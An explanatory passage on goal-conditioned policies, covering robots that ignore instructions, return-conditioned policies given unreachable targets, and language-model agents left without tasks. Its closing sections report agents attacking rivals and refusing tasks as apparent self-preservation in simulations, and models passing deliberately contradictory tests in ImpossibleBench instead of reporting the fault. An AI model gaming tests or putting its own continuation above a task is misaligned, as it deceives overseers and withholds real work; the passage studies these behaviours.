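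When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero, so the robots aren't simply replaying recorded movements. The policies still use vision to recognise the scene and control the arm, even if they don't use it to confirm that the target is there.

Grant and colleagues investigated how π0.5's network could store a location. They recorded its activity during one task and then, while the robot faced a different task, copied that activity into the part of the network that generates movements. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm's movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the current one.

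In a test on a physical arm, the researchers then moved the recorded object 10–15 cm before copying in the activity. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and either closed its gripper on empty air or, if another block was there, picked it up.

Without the copied activity, however, the same physical policy went to the object's new position. This limits what the experiment can explain, because although the network can produce movements tied to a fixed location, an ordinary policy can also correct them using its camera images, at least for a shift of this size. Whether an arm grasps at an absent object probably depends on how much the objects moved in its training data.

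Removing the object also makes the request impossible, which is a different problem from a blank instruction. The next section covers policies with goals they can't achieve.

### Making the instruction matter

Several teams have tried to make VLAs depend more on their instructions. LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, trains two versions of the policy within one network. In one, the part that prepares the action can see only the images. In the other, it can also see the instruction. A further term in the training objective rewards action representations that help predict the instruction better than the images alone do:

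log p(g|s,a) − log p(g|s).

LangForce averaged 66.5% success on SimplerEnv, compared with 55.2% for a similar model. It needs no new demonstrations, and after training it runs only the version that receives the instruction.

If the scene already determines the instruction, the formula's second term is 0 and its first can't be higher than 0, so the method can't improve a perfectly fitted model. The method should therefore help most when at least some scenes in the training data allow more than one task.

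In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) removed the images instead. They cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short movements, described each one in words, and trained the network to produce each movement from its description and the robot's own position.

In one test, researchers gave a standard vision-language-action (VLA) model short instructions such as "lower the object". With the matching image, the arm moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. With the image hidden, this fell to 63%, compared with 50% by chance. With an image from the opposite movement, it fell to 35%, so the arm often followed the image instead of the instruction.

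Combining the new training with ordinary demonstrations raised the success rate on LIBERO by 3.43 percentage points to 96.28%, and on real-world tasks by 45 points to 83.3%. The robots in these tests had correct instructions, so the higher scores could come from better movements as well as from closer attention to the words.

Park and colleagues tested whether VLAs use instructions about how to do a task, such as where to grasp an object. They repeated failed trials from five models, including LangForce, with a correction added to the instruction. For comparison, they also repeated each trial with the correction reversed, and again with the original instruction but a different random seed.

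Together, the three general-purpose models recovered from 12.8% of their failures with the correction, 11.8% with the reversed correction and 28.2% by simply trying again. LangForce recovered from 6.0% of its failures with the correction and 9.5% with another try, a difference that was not statistically significant. A method that helps a robot choose the right task doesn't necessarily help it use other information in the sentence.

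Park and colleagues suspect that training with one instruction per demonstration teaches a model to treat language as a label for the task. When they trained models with a description of each part of the movement, the robots moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of trials, compared with 53% for models trained on the original instructions. But overall task success did not consistently improve, and none of the models reliably followed more demanding instructions, such as to take a particular path around a transparent barrier.

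A robot that depends more on its instruction is not necessarily safe when that instruction is blank. SmolVLA depended on its instruction so heavily that it completed no Object tasks without one, but it may still have moved. Goal dropout wouldn't teach a robot to wait either. Engineers who want it to wait would have to include waiting as a correct response in training.

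## Goals outside the training range and goals that cannot be reached

A clear goal can still be out of range, like floor four for a robot trained on floors one to three, or unreachable, like a kitchen behind a locked door. An out-of-range goal forces the network to extrapolate, but an unreachable one may resemble the goals seen in training. If the building has only four floors, floor five is both out of range and unreachable.

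A policy that imitates relabelled logs has no examples to imitate when the goal is outside the training range or cannot be reached. If no logged trip from state s achieved g, then p(g|s,a) and p(g|s) are both 0, and the Bayes' rule formula for π(a|s,g) becomes 0/0. Training therefore doesn't determine the action, which depends on how the network generalises from goals that did occur. Researchers have studied this most closely for policies whose goal is a score, because they can vary a single number and observe the effect.

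### Requesting a score

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy whose goal is the return-to-go, the total undiscounted reward still to come before the episode ends. In training, each logged step is labelled with the reward the agent went on to collect, a form of hindsight relabelling. A transformer learns to predict the next action from the returns-to-go, states and actions of the last few steps. When the policy runs, an operator sets the target return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the operator requests 100 and the first step earns 3, the next return-to-go is 97.

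In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, pass through an empty room, and reach a door in a third. It earned a reward at the door only if it had the key. The training data were 10,000 random trajectories, and random behaviour succeeds 3.1% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of trials, while an imitation policy with no return input succeeded in 1.6%. The imitation policy copied the mostly unsuccessful data because it had no goal, whereas the Decision Transformer could use the requested return to reproduce the rare successes.

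The return input mattered less in Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 268 in Breakout, and the same network without the return input averaged 139. In Qbert, the averages were 15.4 with the return input and 17.3 without it.

Chen and colleagues then varied the target return over a wide range. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the researchers could prompt the model with returns above the best in its data, which they take as evidence that it can sometimes extrapolate.

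Seaquest is a favourable game for finding extrapolation because the Decision Transformer's main score there was only 2.5 on the same scale, which left plenty of room for better play. A request for a return above the best in the data is much less likely to succeed when the data already contain near-perfect games.

### When the request leaves the data

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) found that the performance of return-conditioned policies can fall significantly when the requested return is higher than any in the data. They trace this to the quality of the data and the network architecture, so two policies trained on the same games may respond differently to the same out-of-range return.

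Their remedy has two parts. Training gives more weight to trajectories with high returns, which narrows the gap between the returns the network is trained on and those an operator is likely to request. An additional penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour when the request is out of range, which in effect makes that behaviour the default for excessive requests.

Whether a request is in range also depends on the situation. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested simulated robot arms on tasks with two phases, such as opening a drawer and then taking an object out of it. Some recordings showed only the first phase, and the others began with the drawer open and showed only the second. The reward was 1 for completing the second phase and 0 otherwise, so every recording that began with a closed drawer had a return of 0. A request for a return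 of 1 is therefore in range only when the drawer is open.

| Policy | Pick and place | Closed drawer | Blocked drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation without a return input | 7% | 38% | 61% |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 48% | 51% | 68% |

The imitation policy had no goal and still did better than the Decision Transformer. It could open the drawer by imitating the first set of recordings, then take out the object by imitating the second. The comparison suggests that an out-of-range goal can be worse than no goal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, since the imitation policy was a diffusion model with a different architecture.

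A request can also move out of range during an episode. Suppose an operator requests 15 points in a game whose second half never yields more than 10. If the policy scores only 3 in the first half, the remaining target is 12, which no recorded game achieved from there. If it scores 18, the remaining target is −3, which never occurs in a game without negative rewards.

A policy may not be able to reliably achieve a return even if that return appears in the data. Suppose a safe move always earns 5 points, while a gamble earns 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Every recorded return of 10 came from the gamble, so a perfectly fitted policy gambles whenever the request is 10, and earns 1 point on average. If the request were 5, the policy would reliably earn 5. Chen and colleagues suggest conditioning on a distribution of returns when outcomes are random.

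### A two-step game

Extrapolating to a higher return often requires combining parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Zhou and colleagues prove that return-conditioned imitation can fail at stitching even when the environment has no randomness and the data include every action in every state. This failure can occur even in a game with two moves.

The first move is left or right, and the second is up or down. Both first moves lead to the same position. In one recorded game, the player goes left for 1 point and then down for 0. In the other, the player goes right for 0 points and then up for 1. Both games total 1, but going left and then up would total 2.

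Suppose an operator requests a return of 2. The training examples label both left and right with a return-to-go of 1, so they don't favour either action. If the network responds to the unfamiliar request by mixing the recorded behaviours, it goes left half the time. It then has 1 point left to earn, goes up and gets 2 in total. The other half of the time it goes right and can earn at most 1, so its average return is at most 1.5.

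A method that learns values does not have this problem. It computes a value of 1 for the second position, because going up from there earns a reward of 1. Going left is then worth 1 + 1 = 2, and going right is worth 0 + 1 = 1.

Zhou and colleagues prove this kind of failure for the Decision Transformer, assuming that it responds to an unseen request with a mixture of recorded policies. Another of their theorems doesn't need that assumption but applies only to methods whose policies see the current state and request without any history. Every such method falls short of the best return by at least 1/2 on some task and dataset.

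A bound of 1/2 can arise from the same game. Suppose that in the recorded data, left instead earned 0 and was followed by up for 1, while right earned 1 and was followed by down for 0. The labels for the four moves would be the same as before, but the best plan would now be right and then up. A policy that goes left with probability p loses at least 1 − p on average in the original game and at least p in the new one, so it must lose at least 1/2 on average in one of them.

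In a maze experiment, half the recorded trips took a long detour to the goal, and the other half stopped partway along the shorter route. The best recorded return was 71.8, but the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, and a policy that imitated only the best 10% of trips averaged 54.0.

Zhou and colleagues' own method averaged 91.5. It learns a simulator from the data, runs the recorded behaviour inside it, and keeps only simulated trips that beat the best recorded return. The final policy trains on those trips, so it does not have to extrapolate when an operator requests a high return.

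### Bringing achieved returns closer to requested ones

A return-conditioned policy can also fail by barely responding to its target. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, report that several existing models behaved almost identically on HalfCheetah regardless of the requested return. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that requested and achieved returns matched almost perfectly on the same simulated robot.

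Yang and Zhang measure the mismatch by running each policy with targets from the bottom to the top of the benchmark's scale. The alignment error is the root mean squared difference between the requested and achieved scores. Part of this error is unavoidable for a policy that can't reach the top of the scale. The table compares the reported errors on one HalfCheetah dataset with two extremes, calculated by assuming that the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100. QT is a variant with a learned value function that pushes it towards high-value actions.

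| Model | Best score | Error if it matched every target up to that score | Error if it always got that score | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 42.6 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| QT | 51.4 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
| Yang and Zhang's model | 65.3 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 12.4 |

The best scores come from a separate evaluation, so the comparison is approximate. It still supports Yang and Zhang's claim that the target had little effect on the older models' output on these data. Their own model appears to follow targets almost perfectly up to its limit, and most of its remaining error appears to come from targets it can't reach.

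Chen and colleagues used a different HalfCheetah dataset, on which the error is less informative. A Decision Transformer would have an error of 29.1 there if it matched every target up to its best score, and 31.8 if it ignored the targets. Yang and Zhang report 30.9, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

The Q-Align DT model also learns a value function. Training raises or lowers the requested return and penalizes the policy if the estimated value of its chosen action does not move in the same direction. Averaged over nine datasets, the alignment error was 9.0, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer.

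They also prove that, if the data cover all possible actions, the policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value in each state as the request grows without limit. A very high request then makes the policy try to do as well as possible, whereas the penalty that Nguyen and colleagues use would keep it close to ordinary recorded behaviour. Both responses come from the training objective the designers chose rather than from the request itself, and how well the first works depends on how accurate the learned values are.

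*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Doctor, a system that checks the estimated values of actions while the policy is running. Doctor samples several targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and executes the action whose estimated value is closest to the original request.

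They call a target feasible in a given situation if some action that the system can reliably evaluate has that value or comes arbitrarily close to it. A target can therefore be infeasible even when it lies between achievable values. For example, if the only two actions are worth 2 and 8, a target of 5 is infeasible.

When the requested value is higher than every estimate, the closest estimate is the highest one, so Doctor also tries to maximise value, but only among the actions it generated. If the request is far out of range, all the nearby targets are too, and the candidate actions may all be poor. Choosing the highest estimate also favours actions whose value the system has overestimated.

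Pei and colleagues reduced the number of high-return examples in several simulated movement tasks and found that Doctor still matched the requested returns more closely than other return-conditioned models. In a simulated clinical task, changing the target let a single policy trade treatment benefit against the risk of adverse events.

### When the goals move to another room

Locations, like scores, can be outside the training range. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) trained agents in four connected rooms, drawing every goal from one room for 20,000 episodes. They then moved the goals to the diagonally opposite room without any signal to the agents. The new goals were reachable, but only through two doorways that the agents had rarely needed.

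All six methods got worse at the switch. Zhang and colleagues explain that trips still ended in the old room after the change, and relabelling counted them as successes at reaching that room, which reinforced going there. Like the mouse that ran to the corner without cheese, an agent with an unfamiliar goal can go to where its training goals used to be.

The paper's own method also learned from the failures and recovered its earlier performance. Ordinary imitation on relabelled trips remained the weakest method. The agents kept learning throughout, so only the results immediately after the switch show how a finished policy would respond. The later results show how quickly each method could adapt.

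### Why an unreachable goal gives no direction

With an unreachable goal, perfect knowledge doesn't help. If the only reward is a 1 on arrival, every action is worth 0. If each step costs 1 until arrival, every action is worth

−1 − γ − γ² − … = −1/(1 − γ),

which is −10 at γ = 0.9. An ideal agent is indifferent between moving towards the goal, moving away and standing still. The table shows how the value approaches this limit as a reachable goal gets farther away.

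| Steps to the goal, γ = 0.9 | Reward of 1 on arrival | Cost of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | −6.51 |
| 20 | 0.122 | −8.78 |
| 50 | 0.005 | −9.95 |
| No route | 0 | −10 |

A learned value function is never exact, so when every action has the same true value, its errors determine what the agent does. Suppose the true value of every action is 0, but the network estimates 0.003 for left, 0.002 for right and 0.001 for staying still. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate goes left every time it is in that state. Its behaviour may therefore look purposeful. For example, a robot may circle the same route or push against a wall.

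A goal 50 steps away causes almost the same difficulty as an unreachable one. If each step carries a penalty, setting off immediately is only 0.005 better than waiting one step, on a scale of 10. Estimation errors larger than that can hide the right direction, so a policy may treat a distant but reachable goal as unreachable.

The errors can also be systematic. If the kitchen door was always open in training, the network correctly learned that the way to the kitchen is through that door, and its estimates still lead the robot there when someone locks it. The robot arm that reached for a missing bottle may have made a similar error. A coding agent can likewise receive a task that looks routine but has no valid solution.

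A penalty per step also gives the agent a reason to end the episode early if it can. When the goal is unreachable, falling down a staircase two steps away incurs a total penalty of 1.9, while carrying on incurs 10. The fall also beats walking to a reachable goal 20 steps away, which incurs 8.78. To prevent this, designers have to add a penalty for falling that is larger than the step penalties it avoids. If the only reward is for arrival and the goal is unreachable, ending the episode is worth 0, the same as everything else.

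A reward based on distance removes the indifference. If the agent is penalized at every step by its distance to the goal, it has an incentive to move to the reachable point nearest the goal and stay there. In the nine-square maze, a robot sent to a blocked north end would stop in the north middle square rather than at the hub, which is the most central square.

The agent may not reach the nearest point if it has to move away from the goal first. Suppose it is 3 metres from the goal and could get within 1 metre, but only by spending four steps at a distance of 5 metres. At γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of its distances to the goal is 30 if it stays and 23.8 if it takes the detour, so the detour is worthwhile. At γ = 0.5, the sums are 6 and 9.5, so the agent stays where it is.

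How designers measure distance also matters. Straight-line distance can lead a robot to the wrong side of a wall, close to the goal but far from any route to it. Zhang and colleagues compared methods in rooms and around obstacles, and two of the methods used straight-line distance as the reward. Their own method learned from the agent's trips which states were close together in time, and its advantage was greater where obstacles made straight-line distance misleading. The goals in those tests were reachable, but a misleading distance should cause the same problem for unreachable ones.

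### Planners that choose impossible targets

Some agents choose their own intermediate goals, to plan a route or to explore. A planner that compares many candidates tends to select the ones it has overestimated. Suppose it considers 100 unreachable targets, each with a true value of 0 and a typical estimation error of 0.05. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 0.125, enough to beat a reachable target with a true value of 0.1. To prevent such choices, the separate evaluator of Zhao and colleagues learns to assign very large distances to infeasible targets.

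Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, address the problem for exploration. They want an agent to choose goals that it has rarely visited but can actually reach. Their score for a goal is

SUN(g|s) = V(s,g) × 1/n(g),

where n(g) is the number of earlier visits to the goal and V(s,g) is E[γ^T], the value of a reward of 1 on arrival. If no policy can reach the goal, V is 0, so the score is 0 however new the place is.

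Adding novelty to value would not give this guarantee. A place the agent can't reach from its current position, with a value of 0 and a novelty of 1, would score 1. A reachable place with a value of 0.5 and 100 earlier visits would score 0.51. Multiplying the two terms gives 0 and 0.005, so the agent chooses the reachable place.

The value also guarantees a minimum chance of arriving soon. Arriving within n steps contributes at most 1 to the average of γ^T, and arriving later contributes at most γ^(n+1), so

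P(T ≤ n) ≥ V(s,g) − γ^(n+1).

At γ = 0.9, a goal with a value of 0.5 must be reached within 20 steps at least 39% of the time.

Both results require the true value. If the network estimates the unreachable place's value as 0.01 instead of 0, that place scores 0.01, twice as much as the reachable one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent using learned values may commit to unreachable goals and possibly stop exploring.

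They therefore let the agent discard a goal and pick another if the goal's estimated value drops below what it was when the agent chose it. In a deterministic environment with exact values, a goal's value never falls as the agent moves towards it. In their tests, which included unreachable areas and one-way moves, the method consistently explored better than the alternatives.

The rule should detect an irreversible wrong turn, provided the network's value estimate reflects the change. It may miss an agent stuck at a locked door, because the estimated value rises as the agent approaches and can stay high once it arrives. Nothing then triggers a new choice until further learning lowers the estimate or the episode ends.

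### Exploring because the goal never comes

An agent that is still learning can respond to an unreachable goal differently from one whose training has finished. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step, all its value estimates start at 0, and each new estimate replaces the old one. The first time the agent tries an action in some state, the estimate for that action falls to −1, while the estimates for untried actions stay at 0. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore try every action in that state before repeating one, so it explores even without a bonus for reaching new places.

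This depends on the estimates starting too high. If the only reward is for arrival and the estimates start at 0, failure leaves them all at 0 and gives the agent no reason to try anything else. Even with a penalty of 1 per step, the effect is temporary, because once the agent has learned enough, every estimate reaches −1/(1 − γ) and the agent is indifferent again.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments with neural networks. Their method imitates relabelled trips, but it also uses a second network to estimate how close each trip's final state was to the original goal. If it was far away, training lowers the predicted chance of success for the actions on that trip. The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, so after a series of failures it eventually switches to a different action.

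To test this, researchers briefly trained agents to move right whatever their goal was, then let them learn as usual. Agents that learned by ordinary imitation of relabelled trips never lost the habit, because each trip to the right counted as a success at reaching somewhere on the right. Agents given feedback on failures began to make much more varied choices, then recovered almost fully.

In another experiment, agents started without any random practice trips and had to get around an obstacle. Agents that learned only from relabelled successes got stuck. Agents that learned only from failures improved slowly, and agents that used both did best.

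These goals were all reachable, so the experiments don't show how long an agent would keep exploring for one that wasn't. The mechanism suggests that failures would keep changing its behaviour as long as training continued. After training stops, failures no longer change the predictions. Unless the policy remembers earlier attempts or chooses partly at random, it will take the same action each time it returns to the same state, however often that action has failed.

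## Language-model agents given no task or an impossible one

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and carries out part of its output as actions, such as saving a note or sending a message. The agent follows a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g), where a is the action, g is the user's instruction and s is everything else the model has received so far. A robot arm given the instruction "put the bowl on the stove" follows the same kind of policy.

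A language-model agent receives its instruction as part of a longer text, much as the cheese was a few pixels in a picture of the maze. Unlike NoMaD, it has no separate goal input that an operator could mask. Deleting the instruction leaves the system prompt (standing text that developers place before the conversation), descriptions of the agent's tools and any notes in its memory. Any of these can suggest a task, as the objects on the table did for robots given a blank instruction.

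The unconditional policy weights each possible goal by p(g|s), the probability of goal g given state s. For a language-model agent, s includes all the text left in the context when no task is given, so a new system prompt changes the weights. This only roughly describes a finished agent, because developers also train these models on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. That training may favour being helpful or finishing something, whatever the prompt contains.

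*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) similarly argues that an agent's system prompt and design still constrain the immediate goals it sets for itself, even if the prompt asks only for something as vague as long-term creative impact.

### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each without assigning them a task. Each run had ten cycles, in which the model could reason, use its tools and write a closing response. It received that response as a private note at the start of the next cycle. Its tools let it store, read, search and delete notes in a lasting memory, and message a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations. The model could write code but not run it.

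Szeider sorted the runs into three groups. Some agents set themselves a project and worked through it. Others ran experiments on their own behaviour, and the rest wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
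| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent recalled what it knew about ant colonies, designed a route-finding algorithm based on them, wrote a program to test it, and then found four bugs by tracing through the code without running it. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead and recorded the failed prediction as a discovery. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and applied the puzzle to itself.

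The consistency within models is unlikely to be due to chance. If we shuffled the 18 labels at random, a given model's three runs would all match only about 9% of the time, but they all matched for three of the six models. The groups are less certain because Szeider derived them from the same 18 runs.

Szeider also used low temperatures, where a model nearly always chooses its most likely wording, so repeated runs had less chance to diverge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4's runs at temperature zero still fell into all three groups.

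The agents did have some direction. Their system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also included a description of each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and an instruction to choose proactively what to explore. An agent that sat idle would have been ignoring its prompt. The operator gave further direction when the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, describing the aim as seeing what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The runs therefore show how each model responds to a vague request to explore rather than to the absence of a goal.

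### What no agent asked for

In the 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue past the end of its session. Asking for more tools would have been the closest equivalent here to moving somewhere with more options, and the agents could have done so with one message to the operator.

The sample is too small to rule such requests out. If the runs were independent and equally likely to include a request, zero requests in 18 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. For any single model, zero in three would be compatible with up to 63%.

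The agents also had little reason to ask for more, since nothing they had been given to do required more tools and the prompt assured them that each cycle would lead straight to another. They had no money to spend, no files to take and no warning of a shutdown. The result is reasonable evidence that these models did not routinely seek more power over ten cycles in this setting, but it doesn't show what they would do with a bank account or a limited lifespan.

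### Energy, food and death in simulated worlds

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, added scarcity by placing agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple creatures gather food on a grid. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by stepping onto an energy source. They could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt listed these rules but gave no goal.

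The agents gathered energy anyway. In single-agent tests, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. In a separate test with plentiful food, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They ran this test with the ordinary prompt and again with one extra sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

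| Model | Trials with an attack, ordinary prompt | Trials with an attack, extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five models that never attacked, shared its energy in 83% of trials with the ordinary prompt. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and one of six with the extra sentence. A gap that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

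Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks under the ordinary prompt may reflect genuine survival instincts learned from human writing. But if one sentence can remove most of the attacks, they depend heavily on how the model interprets the scene. Framing also mattered in *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), which gave 21 agents harmless scenarios. How often an agent took risky actions depended strongly on its assigned persona and on whether the scenario was presented as real. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that small design choices can change the outcome of such simulations, by amounts that differ between models.

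The gathering may have a simpler explanation in the prompt, which included the rule that an agent whose energy drops below zero will "die". Each turn, the prompt also included the agent's current energy and a question about what the agent wanted to do next. In stories and games, which are common in training text, a character with falling energy usually looks for food. A model that continues the text in the usual way will do the same, even though the prompt never states that survival is the goal. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording, but they kept the rule about dying. A cleaner test would give the energy level a neutral name and omit any mention of death.

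Masumori and Ikegami instructed language-model agents to fetch a treasure. With a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the only route crossed a poison zone, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. However, the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would die soon, so agents could also have refused because the goal looked unreachable if they expected to die before collecting the treasure.

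### Removing the motivation from the prompt

*TerraLingua* (2026) compares prompts with and without an explicit motivation. Twenty agents, all running a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, started on a grid with scarce food. Each began with 50 units of energy, lost one per step and lived at most 100 steps. Agents could move, eat, reproduce, give or steal energy, and leave written notes for others. The researchers ran each prompt five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

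| Motivation in the prompt | Average time the population lasted | Notes and other texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the rules of the world | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 steps | 9.6 |

An agent that ate nothing would die after 50 steps, and a well-fed one after 100. A population that lasts 1,590 steps must therefore span at least 16 successive lifetimes, with agents eating and reproducing throughout. Removing the motivation barely shortened the population's survival, while encouraging creativity led agents to write instead of eating, and their populations soon died out. These agents gathered food when the prompt contained no competing aim.

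Even without a motivation, the prompt was far from neutral. It described each agent as an "autonomous living being" that would die if its energy reached zero, and it included instructions for regaining energy. Each agent also had personality traits, one of which set its reproductive drive from low to strong. No setting removed the drive entirely, so the agents' reproduction can't count as unprompted.

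After a thousand steps of simulation, a population's behaviour reflects selection as well as what the model does by default. Agents that neglect food die early, so those still alive later are mostly ones that gathered it. In *TerraLingua*, offspring also inherited their parent's traits with small random changes, which let selection favour traits that help agents survive and reproduce.

Scarcity doesn't fully explain aggression either. *TerraLingua* found the most aggression between members of a group when food was plentiful, although those agents also had a longer memory than most of the others. Aggression was rare overall.

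Other simulations also build survival into the situation. The rules that *MicroVerse* (2026) gives its agents begin with a section titled "The world and survival". In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), the prompt contains no advice on strategy or survival, but agents die when their food runs out. Agents do gather resources without being told to, at least where a resource keeps them running. None of these experiments shows them accumulating a resource that has no stated use.

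### Agents with a real budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) replaced simulated energy with money. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model call was charged to the agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money stopped operating. The agents had lasting memory, could post online and could receive payments.

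At first, the agents used their software platform's default system prompt. It described each agent as a personal assistant with no goals of its own and included the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". The agents did little except react to messages.

In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed that instruction and the habit of staying silent when idle, and instead described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Activity that didn't follow a recent message then rose steeply. They made several other changes during the run and acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous behaviour from the effect of the new description.

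Neither period shows an agent without a goal. The first prompt prohibited gathering resources, and the second invited the agent to behave like a living thing whose existence depended on its budget. The agents could also come across public information about the project, and several discussed it.

Even with this encouragement, no agent earned enough to replace its initial funds of $600. Every attempt to sell something ran into blocked accounts or a lack of interest. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had compiled from its own writing. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music but earned nothing from them.

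Masumori and colleagues observed no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. They caution that this does not guarantee safety, because people monitored the agents, controlled their resources and could halt any of them. They also note that a model that handles an assigned problem well is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. An agent's failure to accumulate resources may therefore reflect a lack of skill or opportunity as much as a lack of inclination.

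### Tasks with no valid solution

An agent can also receive a clear task that is impossible to complete as described. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming problems with automatic tests that were changed to contradict the written description. In one example, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test expects 3. Any program that passes this test must violate the description. The model's main instructions were to stop and explain any such fault rather than work around it.

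Models often passed the tests anyway. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 did so about three quarters of the time when one expected answer was wrong, and about half the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, it passed only about 3% of the time. More capable models generally passed more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

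The remaining cases were not all honest reports of a problem. The score counts only whether the program passed, so an agent that tried to satisfy the tests and failed gets the same result as one that explained the contradiction.

The instructions made a large difference on short problems with contradictory tests. When the prompt asked for a function that met the description and told the model not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the time. With the stricter instruction to stop and explain, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The wording had no statistically significant effect on the original, solvable problems. It mattered less on the larger software tasks, where GPT-5 passed 66% of the time with the looser instructions and 54% with the strict ones.

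Allowing agents to resubmit after a failure also had a small effect. It raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38% on the software tasks with contradictory tests, and it raised success on the solvable versions from 80% to 83%.

When a goal is unreachable and nothing else counts, every action has the same value. These agents, however, could still pass the tests even though they could not do the task correctly. Training that rewarded passing tests could lead a model to aim for that instead. Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on the impossible tasks to nearly zero. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on solvable tasks.

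In the main experiments, agents had to keep going for a fixed number of turns even after identifying the fault, so Zhong and colleagues also tried letting them stop at once by flagging the task for a human. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.
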